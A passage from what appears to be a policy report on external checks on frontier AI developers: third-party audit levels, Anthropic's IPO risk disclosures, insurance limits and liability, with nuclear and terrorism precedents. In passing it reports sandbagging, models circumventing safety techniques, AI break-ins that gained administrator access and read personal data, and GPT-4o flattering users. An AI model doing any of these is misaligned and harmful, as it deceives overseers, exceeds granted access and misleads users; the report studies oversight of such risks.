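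The auditor also has no stated right to see any particular information. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the company doesn't have to publish it or delay a release. The board committee has to see that the company fixes the problem, but it can decide what counts as fixed. Stan notes that the auditor also has no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive the first report two years later without breaking any rule on timing.

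### What an auditor would need to see

The most detailed proposal for such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), appeared eight months before the accord. It defines a frontier audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Miles Brundage works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes these audits. Some of his co-authors work for organizations that could be paid to help with them, including AIUC and the model testers METR and Apollo Research. Not all the co-authors endorse every claim in the paper.

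They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company that owns it. A developer might submit its best-behaved model for testing while its engineers use a stronger one internally with fewer safeguards. A model that passed in March might be given access to a web browser in April. Strict filters on a public chatbot are little help if a thief can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without the filters. An auditor who reads only the company's own documents could miss any of these problems.

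An outside auditor would need to test the models herself. With "black-box" access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than this. Even the least demanding audit under AVERI's proposal goes further. The auditor tries several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning, and switches off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, to see what the model could do for somebody who got around them. In a more demanding audit, she also gets a partial view of the model's internals, which might help her detect sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

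An auditor can learn from records and interviews who approved a release and whether anyone objected. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about model security months before its AI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An auditor who tested only the finished model would probably not have learned of those warnings, while one who read internal emails or spoke to the staff might have. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check how the company uses its computing hardware, since a large amount of unexplained computing could mean that it has trained a model it didn't mention.

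They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how confident the auditor can be in her conclusions.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What she can conclude | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | That one system has or lacks certain problems, if what the company told her is true | Yes, with a few early examples |
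| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of important systems; logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | More about the company as a whole, though she could still miss deliberate deception | Expected by mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting secrets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to look into any concern | That subtle errors are unlikely, with more protection against deception | No |
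| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough to fully understand the company's systems, hardware and governance | That the company has not deceived her about anything significant | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. All six signatories could satisfy the accord with audits at AAL-1 or below. If they did, the public would have an opinion from outside auditors who could catch honest mistakes but would probably not catch a company that hid its most dangerous model.

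### Can the auditor say what she finds?

Evaluators who get special access usually work under confidential contracts that differ between companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence when evaluators test a model, what they test and what they publish. A company that dislikes a finding may not invite the same evaluator to test its next model.

AVERI's proposal includes standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. It also calls for legal safe harbors for auditors who act in good faith, because a tester who breaks through a model's safeguards could otherwise be sued, even if that was the purpose of the test. But an auditor who can never be sued has less reason to be careful, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow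 accepted good practice.

Under the proposal, the board and senior executives would get the full report, regulators would sometimes get it, and everyone else would see a summary or a redacted version. Redaction is sensible for a passage about how to make a pathogen, but a company that controls the redactions can also remove embarrassing findings. The auditor could at least write the public conclusion herself and state where she disagreed with a redaction.

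A published finding can also become outdated within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change. The certificates now sold to deployers normally last for a fixed period instead.

### Accountants or model testers?

The accord lets a company hire an "auditor or evaluator", so accounting firms and technical testers can both apply for the work. The accounting firm EY had guidance for boards on its website by early November (Duggan, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). Desai argues that neither kind of firm is automatically qualified to judge everything about an AI system.

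| | Accounting and assurance firms | Technical evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Best at judging | Whether controls exist, who runs them and whether the records support the company's account | What a model can do, and whether its safeguards survive an attack |
| Likely to miss | A test that was too easy | Weak management, poor records and missing results |
| Answer to | The client, and for licensed accountants a state board and professional rules | The client or funder, with no licensing body |
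| Who pays | Usually the company under audit | It varies, but some get money from developers and most need their goodwill for access |

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a beginner make a nerve agent. An accountant could confirm that the company tested the model when it said it did and that nobody altered the result, but she probably couldn't tell whether the test questions were too easy. A chemist at an evaluation group could write harder questions but might not think to check whether the company had run the test five times and reported the best result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire subcontractors with different skills, which seems the only realistic way to audit a whole company.

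A mixed team would still depend on a few clients for its income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after an accounting fraud, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI auditors would have only a few large clients available. An evaluation group with 40 staff and two paying developers might have to lay off half its staff if one developer left.

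Desai adds that a firm shouldn't judge controls it helped design. AIUC comes close to doing that, but Desai praises AIUC's new joint product with the accountants' institute in the same article. Desai's firm earns fees from AIUC-1 audits.

Government testers don't depend on developers for their income. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found problems before a release, which developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and would rather have governments supervise private auditors.

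### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on how auditors respond to incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

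About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff also visited some of the plants soon after the auditor and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The difference held even for audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so a few incompetent firms can't fully explain the false reports.

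The plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters. Those plants probably reacted most because the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment didn't measure their separate effects. But it showed that the same auditors can become far more honest when the company they inspect no longer chooses and pays them.

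### Would the same rules work for six AI companies?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. The six signatories could pay into a common fund according to their size, and a separate body could use it to pay every auditor a fixed fee. An auditor who reported problems would then earn as much as one who didn't. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This overseer could run the fund, though they propose it mainly to set standards and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

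Random assignment would be harder because so few teams are qualified. If there were three, each would audit two of the six companies, and some might already have advised or worked for the company they drew. A team also needs months to learn how a company's systems fit together, and a new draw every year would waste much of that knowledge. A draw every three years might be a reasonable compromise.

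Back-checks worked well in Gujarat partly because a second reading from the same chimney could settle whether the first was honest. A second audit of an AI model is less conclusive, because two expert teams can sincerely disagree about whether the model would help somebody build a weapon. A checker could still find out whether the auditor ran the tests she reported and whether rerunning them gives similar scores. The checker should probably repeat a few tests from every audit, because redoing one whole audit in five would cover only about one company a year.

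The most serious difference is the lack of a regulator. A Gujarat plant with an honest auditor had a reason to clean up because the state could punish it. The accord's auditors report to a board committee, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores them. The experiment supports changing how frontier auditors are chosen and paid, but it gives little reason to think that honest reports alone would make developers safer.

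### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their training methods. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already open confidential files to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict contracts. A developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises. This would work for most documents, but with so few qualified teams, the same people may soon audit a rival. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that auditors can carry good safety practices from one developer to another, but a developer might well worry that they would also pass on its confidential methods. Its lawyers may also object that the company could lose its legal protection if an auditor sees a privileged report.

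Security is a stronger objection, since every extra person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another target. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Auditors can reduce the danger by working on the developer's own machines and taking no copies. The proposal also suggests that AI could summarize material too sensitive to show them. But both methods make the audit less reliable, because the auditor has to depend on tools that a dishonest company might tamper with. That may be acceptable at AAL-1 or AAL-2, which mostly catch honest errors. AAL-4 is supposed to rule out deception and would need better technology.

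The direct cost should be manageable for large developers. Employing 20 specialists for six months at an annual salary of $400,000 each would cost $4 million. That is about 0.8% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that California's law counts as large. An audit can also benefit the company by reassuring customers and helping show a court that the company took reasonable care.

Holding back a model for two months while auditors finish could cost a developer more than the audit fees, because it may lose customers to a developer that doesn't wait. Desai also worries that smaller developers couldn't afford a demanding audit, and wants the requirements to match the risk. Brundage and colleagues accept that voluntary audits can put responsible companies at a disadvantage, so they want wide participation. Six companies take part under the accord, but each can still choose the auditor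 and scope that will delay it least.

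## What does Anthropic's share prospectus show about the three channels?

The White House Accord lets an AI company decide how closely outsiders look at its safety, but a company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that describes the main risks to its business and includes accounts that an independent auditor has checked. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed one for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two outside law firms, Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields. Anthropic wrote the document to sell shares and to protect itself from the people who buy them, and both motives affect the wording.

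### Why companies list so many risks

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a prospectus to discuss the main factors that make the shares a risky investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who lose money can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully, but the company has almost no defense.

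Buyers can recover at most the offering price of their shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that investors had bought 980 million shares at $83 each, so the maximum is about $81.3 billion, more than 80,000 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. A real award would probably be far smaller, because it would cover only the fall in the share price that the misleading statement caused. Still, adding a page of warnings costs very little by comparison.

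Warnings also help a company in court, where judges often dismiss a claim over an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompanied the forecast. Congress has given listed companies further protection for forecasts but excluded IPOs, so a company selling shares for the first time depends more on its warnings.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of these lists. Anthropic's has 69,800 words, the quantum computing company Quantinuum's has 50,400 and Meta's had 15,600. Anthropic's lawyers wrote more than 90 pages, even though the SEC has required a short summary of any list over 15 pages since 2020.

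A company risks a lawsuit if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had reported no significant change in its risks after finding a flaw that exposed users' data. Lawyers who draft risk factors therefore have a reason to ask staff what has already gone wrong. Mills reports that Anthropic's filing includes the security tests in which its models entered other organizations' systems. In one, a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed settings and read somebody's personal information.

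### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes more specific admissions. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or weaken the training of its successors. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

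Anthropic adds on page 28 that it might not notice a large acceleration in its own progress until afterwards (quoted in Carpenter 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). These statements about how a developer could lose control are fairly precise, and an outside evaluator could turn some of them into questions, such as which alignment measurements have become less reliable since the previous model.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who has long warned about extinction from AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second kind of prospectus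 for the public.

Securities lawyers had little precedent for warning investors about extinction. The State of AI, a newsletter, points out that the rules on risk factors assume the worst outcome is financial, so such a warning is either the most important one ever filed or a category error. It adds that the lawyers were under pressure from inside the company to include the subject, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%. Investors could have quoted him against Anthropic if the prospectus had left it out.

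OpenAI's lawyers may soon face the same problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Cooley and Wachtell are working on OpenAI's listing. Partners at Cooley wrote the advice to keep public statements about safety plain and nontechnical.

### Does a warning change what the company does?

A risk factor doesn't oblige a company to reduce the risk, and Anthropic's warnings leave it free to delay a model or to release it too early. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a model that needs more testing, and that it could lose customers as a result. This warning protects Anthropic if it delays a model and the share price falls. Anthropic also warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop,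 validate, and implement" safety measures, which protects it from investors if it releases a model too early.

The warnings could still influence conduct indirectly. Lawyers and bankers have to question engineers to draft them, and the answers reach directors, who could be personally liable for a misleading prospectus. The warnings also protect Anthropic against claims by investors, but they might weaken its defense against claims by other people. If a model later helped somebody attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic had foreseen this kind of harm.

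There is little evidence of such effects so far. Anthropic had already disclosed the four break-ins before it filed the prospectus. A better sign is Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* on November 30, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. A listed company can evidently still slow down, but nothing connects the delay to the risk factors.

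Investors don't seem to have demanded more caution. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares, according to *S-1/A-3*, an amended filing. It eventually sold 980 million. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day of trading 17% above the offer price.

Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction and is choosing between Anthropic's shares and a fund that owns supermarkets. Extinction would make both worthless, so that risk gives her no reason to prefer the fund. She does have a reason to worry about a smaller disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic but leave the supermarkets open. Even then, she can lose only what she paid for the shares, however many people the disaster harms.

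### What Anthropic admits about its insurance

Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer, and perhaps not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover it. This fits Trout's estimate that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. By EconoTimes' account, Anthropic also doubts that insurers have the necessary expertise. The doubt about expertise matters more for safety, because an insurer that doesn't understand a model can't tell its developer what to fix.

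Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, picks out three less dramatic disclosures. Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities against other parties' legal losses. Its directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive. Its insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied.

Uncapped indemnities can make a company liable to many customers for the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude gives 1,000 business customers code that infringes the same copyright, and each customer loses $5 million in court. If Anthropic had promised to cover them all, it would owe $5 billion. That liability gives Anthropic a strong reason to prevent harms for which its customers could be sued, but much less reason to protect people whose injuries nobody can trace to a particular customer's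 use of Claude.

A rise in the price of directors' and officers' insurance is harder to interpret. Directors of a listed company face more shareholder lawsuits, so an insurer would charge more after an IPO even if the company's AI were perfectly safe. Insurers could ask the board about safety when the policy is renewed, but Baker and Griffith found that insurers did little to limit misconduct at other companies.

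The settlement is the best test so far of a frontier developer's insurance against a large loss. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would pay part of the money from its own funds, but EconoFact, a nonpartisan economics publication, found it unclear how much. The split matters because any money Anthropic paid itself gave it a reason to be more careful with the next data set, while any money the insurers paid gave mainly them a reason to want that care.

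### How do OpenAI and the largest companies cover themselves?

OpenAI's reported cover is small too. People familiar with the policy told the Financial Times that it covers up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another person said the figure was much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, October 2025). A $300 million insurance payout would still have left Anthropic owing $1.2 billion of the authors' settlement.

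Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that helped OpenAI, said that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide models. He added that they can't afford accumulation risk. Brokers earn more when insurers offer more cover, but the size of OpenAI's policy supports his claim about capacity.

Both companies had therefore considered self-insurance, which means setting aside their own money, including money from investors, to pay claims. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, but had not done so at the time. Microsoft, Meta and Google already used captives for other risks. These reports are more than a year old, and either company may have changed its arrangements since.

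Anthropic now has far more money to cover its own losses. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it had $131 billion on hand, and its share of the IPO added $79 billion before fees. On paper, that $210 billion could pay a judgment ten times as large as the most that Trout thinks insurers could cover. But Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), more than four times its cash, though the bills presumably arrive over many years. Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others. A judgment well below $210 billion might therefore still bankrupt Anthropic.

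Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, but it also removes an outside insurer that might have asked awkward questions. If a company's captive insurer buys reinsurance, the reinsurer can fill that role, because it has its own money at stake and can insist on seeing the safety tests.

### Why a catastrophe that hasn't happened stays out of the accounts

The auditor of a prospectus gives an opinion on the accounts, not on the 90 pages of risks. This work is separate from the safety audits in the White House Accord. But American accounting rules require companies to account for some uncertain losses, called loss contingencies, and to classify them by how likely payment is.

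| Chance of having to pay | Meaning | What the company does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Likely | Records a loss now if it can reasonably estimate the amount | The $1.5 billion settlement, once Anthropic had agreed to it |
| Reasonably possible | More than remote, but less than likely | Describes it in the notes, with an estimate or a statement that it can't make one | A copyright lawsuit that could go either way |
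| Remote | Slight | Usually nothing | A lawsuit with no merit |

If a loss is probable and the company can estimate only a range, it records the best estimate within the range, or the lowest figure if no estimate is better than the others. For example, a company that expects to pay between $4 million and $10 million might record $4 million.

A future catastrophe stays out of the accounts mainly because a company can record a loss only if it had already incurred it by the date of the accounts. Even if Anthropic's scientists were 60% confident that a model would cause a disaster next year, Anthropic would not yet owe anyone money for it. The rule explicitly covers companies that have no insurance against injuring others, and does not count exposure to that risk as a loss. Moving money into a captive insurer would not change this, because the parent company would still own the money.

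Anthropic's accounts show a large loss caused by the rise in its stock's value, but no loss for the chance of a catastrophe. According to EconoTimes, the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that most of it arose because the stock's rise increased the recorded value of notes Anthropic had issued to investors.

Auditors also have to find out about legal claims that a company might prefer not to disclose. Because auditors aren't lawyers, they have the company send its lawyers an inquiry letter listing its lawsuits and likely claims. The lawyers reply directly to the auditors, correct any mistakes in the list, and may comment on the company's chances.

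Lawyers and accountants agreed on the limits of these replies in the 1970s. Lawyers normally comment on a claim nobody has yet made only if the client has listed it and asked them to. They also avoid predicting the result of a lawsuit unless it is fairly clear, because an opponent might obtain the letter and a frank answer could waive the client's legal privilege. There can be much more to discuss once people start suing, as they have over copyright. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that courts have not settled how copyright applies to AI training. An auditor can ask lawyers about that dispute, but the inquiry letter gives her no reason to ask what the next model could do.

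Suppose the trucking company's agent has sent solvents past a school for a month without an accident. The company's lawyer knows, but nobody has a claim, so she has nothing to put in her reply to the auditor. If a truck then overturns and 30 families sue, the lawyer will list the lawsuits in her next reply and the next accounts may show a loss of several million dollars, but the auditor would have done her job correctly both times.

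## Can these channels see catastrophic risk?

Accountants leave a future AI catastrophe out of a developer's accounts because the developer doesn't yet owe anybody money for it. Lawyers, insurers and safety auditors don't have to follow that rule, so they could act before a catastrophe happens. To do so, they would have to notice the danger, gain something by reducing it, and have enough power over the developer to change what it does.

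Someone can easily have one of these without the others. A company's lawyer might read a scientist's memo about a dangerous model but have no authority to stop its release. An insurer could refuse to cover the company but will probably never see the memo.

### What an insurer stands to lose

Suppose a disaster would do harm X, for which the developer is legally responsible, and the developer's policy has a limit of L. On average the insurer can expect to pay

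E[min(X, L)]

where min(X, L) is the smaller of the two amounts and E is the average over everything that might happen, with likelier outcomes counting for more. Harm above L adds nothing to this figure.

In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its insurance covers at most $500 million.

| | Most it can lose | Expected loss per year | Yearly saving if the chance halves |
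|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Developer | $100 billion | $100 million | About $50 million |
| Insurer | $500 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |

A safeguard that halved the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster for $10 million a year would be a bargain for society and worth buying for the developer. But it would save the insurer less than the $400,000 salary of one specialist to look for it. The same insurer might face a one-in-fifty chance of a $500 million copyright judgment against the developer. That would cost it $10 million a year on average, 20 times as much as the disaster, so an underwriter with a week to review this client would sensibly spend it on copyright.

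A policy this small also creates negligible moral hazard, because the developer would lose everything in the disaster with or without it.

The result depends heavily on the coverage limit. If insurers covered $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the most they could offer one company, halving the chance of a catastrophe would save them $10 million a year, enough to pay for a team of engineers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) suggests that raising a developer's liability far above, say, $200 billion would probably not make it more careful, because there are only so many safeguards to pay for. If so, insurers wouldn't need to cover the whole trillion dollars to want most of the useful safeguards. But the largest reported cover for an AI developer is OpenAI's, at up to $300 million.

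The timescales make the problem worse. Most liability policies last a year, so an insurer that pays for a two-year study of how models escape control may lose the client to a competitor before the results arrive. An underwriter who insured this developer for 30 years would have a 97% chance of never seeing the disaster, in which case her record would look just as good if she had ignored the risk.

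Liability insurers also pay only when somebody has a valid claim against the policyholder. Trout gives the example of the gradual decline of American newsrooms. Many companies and habits contributed to it, so nobody would know whom to sue. At the other extreme, a disaster might leave no working courts or no living claimants. In both cases the insurer would expect to pay nothing, however bad the harm.

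### When one flaw produces thousands of claims

A policy limit protects an insurer from one enormous claim but not from thousands of ordinary claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of AI cover to each of 10,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely pay more than $120 million.

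Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in it harms all their customers. The insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average is still $100 million a year, but a bad year could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it gives them a stronger reason to worry about AI catastrophes than any single policy does.

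Trout and colleagues list several ways that many companies could suffer losses at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A similar mistake could quickly spread to every product built on a model. Security researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every company using Salesforce's AI agents. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on. A single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for the same practice. Agents from different companies might also trigger each other, as automated trading programs have done in sudden market crashes.

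None of these has yet caused a catastrophic loss. Many companies that build on AI models keep a backup model from another supplier, and developers often fix flaws quickly. But Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same few models, and they guess that at most 50 people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full time.

For now, insurers protect themselves mainly with exclusions and low limits, so they have little need to study how likely such a loss is.

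### What lawyers and auditors stand to lose

Negligence law has no policy limit, which gives lawyers one advantage over insurers. Trout and colleagues explain that American courts decide whether a company was negligent by weighing the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would prevent. A company that follows common practice can still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court faulted the owner because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

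In the trillion-dollar example, a court that reasoned this way would count the full $500 million a year that the safeguard saves. If the safeguard cost $200 million, leaving it out would be negligent. But the developer's own expected loss would still be only $100 million a year, so leaving the safeguard out would be cheaper for the developer even though the law requires it.

Courts also normally make a negligent company pay only for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen. Anthropic would struggle to call loss of control unforeseeable after warning investors about it, so its lawyers have a reason to ask the engineers what they are doing to prevent it. The trucking company's lawyer, who has no such reason, will ask what the agent might tell a customer about solvents, but probably not whether the model behind it could escape from its developer.

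An auditor has even less incentive to reduce the risk. Suppose an audit firm worth $50 million would be ruined if it had approved the developer's controls just before the disaster. Halving the chance of the disaster would save the firm an expected $25,000 a year. If the developer pays the firm $4 million a year, keeping the client is worth far more.

Auditors also mostly examine past records, which make it hard to judge the risk of a rare disaster. The developer in the example has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer ten times as dangerous has a 90% chance. An auditor who compared their records over a decade would probably find no disasters in either. She could tell the developers apart only by testing their models and safeguards, which she will do only if the agreed scope and criteria include them.

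Even then, people can follow a procedure and avoid the uncomfortable question. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a habit of "strategic overlooking" despite formal compliance. More encouragingly, other research they cite found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how they manage danger as well as whether they meet minimum requirements.

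### The nuclear bargain

Trout's best case for insurers as regulators of catastrophic risk is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, electricity companies didn't want to build reactors without insurance, and insurers didn't want to sell much of it. A 1957 government study, described in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, estimated that a bad accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Officials used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor each year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

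Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. It limited a reactor owner's liability to $560 million per accident, 8% of the property damage in the study. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, explains that private insurers would provide only $60 million of that coverage, so the government provided the other $500 million at low rates. Victims could not sue the owner for more than $560 million.

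Under the system that developed, a reactor's owner must carry insurance and pays for an accident regardless of fault, and victims can't claim from anyone else, such as the company that built the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the insurance covers injury, illness, death, property damage and evacuees' living expenses. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments that every reactor owner must make after an accident.

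Critics thought this was still far too little. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that a serious accident would leave many victims with inadequate compensation or none. Kierans and colleagues observe that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

Insurers share the private liability cover for nuclear reactors through a pool now called American Nuclear Insurers. The pool has a monopoly on this cover, so it can pay for safety work without a competitor copying that work and charging less. Its engineers inspect reactors, make recommendations to owners and add surcharges for worse sites. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the regulator's safety reports and with a safety index the industry usually keeps private.

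But the insurers never had much to lose. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a report for the NRC, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) calculated that the worst possible single accident in 1980 would have cost the pool $460 million, half of which foreign reinsurers would have paid. The other half was about 4% of one year's profits for the insurers they examined. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, most of the pool members' annual reports barely mentioned it, and some had more about hurricanes. Trout adds that the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has hardly risen since 1957.

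Reactor owners also insure each other through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). In 1981, NEIL covered the cost of replacement electricity when an accident shut down a member's reactor for a long time. After a loss, it could charge every member up to five times the normal yearly premium, so each owner had a reason to worry about the others' carelessness.

NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants for the industry. Trout's 2024 paper describes how the institute, after a power company ignored its warnings, once took them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the firing of the chief executive and the chief operating officer. No lawyer, insurer or auditor is known to have done anything similar at an AI developer.

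Nuclear power differs from AI in two ways that make it risky to expect the same from AI insurers. First, a meltdown destroys an expensive power plant, so owners want to prevent one even if nobody outside is hurt. If an AI model helped somebody start an epidemic, the developer's computers would be undamaged. Second, reactors had a powerful government regulator throughout. Trout credits insurers with a good part of the large fall in serious incidents at American reactors, but he does not compare those reactors with any that had the regulator and no insurers.

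### Did insurers know the odds better than the government?

Trout argues that nuclear insurers also judged the danger more accurately than the government did. He reports that their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated one in 20,000. Trout dates the insurers' accuracy to "at least as early as the 1970s" in his January 2026 article.

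The first figure comes from a report by Chernick and colleagues, which doesn't support that date. They worked backward from the premiums insurers charged in 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, when it was much easier to believe in accidents. Their estimate, a range of 1 in 750 to 1 in 200, was for accidents that would close a plant permanently, whereas the government's figure was for core melts. They warned that the two were "not strictly comparable".

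Wood, an economist who had worked for the NRC, offers a fairer test because he used premiums from 1973. For the top layer of cover, between $40 million and $95 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million. About $580 of that was available to pay claims, so insurers would break even if they paid out the $1 million once in about 1,700 years. Claims from Three Mile Island came to only $25 million, which falls in a lower and more expensive layer, where the same method gives a break-even rate of one payout in 1,060 years.

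| Source of the estimate | Yearly chance per reactor of a loss like Three Mile Island's | Chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 33,000 | 1.5% |
| Insurers' 1973 premiums | 1 in 1,060 | 38% |
| Experience, with one such accident in about 500 reactor-years | 1 in 500 | 63% |

The insurers, who had set their prices before the accident, were off by a factor of two, while the government was off by a factor of 66. One accident can't prove much, but this one makes the government's estimate hard to believe.

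Still, premiums are an imperfect guide to the losses insurers expected. Insurers may have added something for profit or caution, and the price of the top layer may have been just a minimum charge, since the pools' general manager said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million. The insurers sold no coverage above $95 million, so their prices contain no estimate for the accidents that could have killed thousands of people.

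### Terrorism and pandemics

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, they usually covered it in American business policies at no extra cost, even though earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Because lenders often required the insurance, construction projects stopped and airlines grounded planes until the government stepped in.

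Insurance would have covered only part of the damage anyway. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. Most of the rest came from people changing what they did and bought out of fear.

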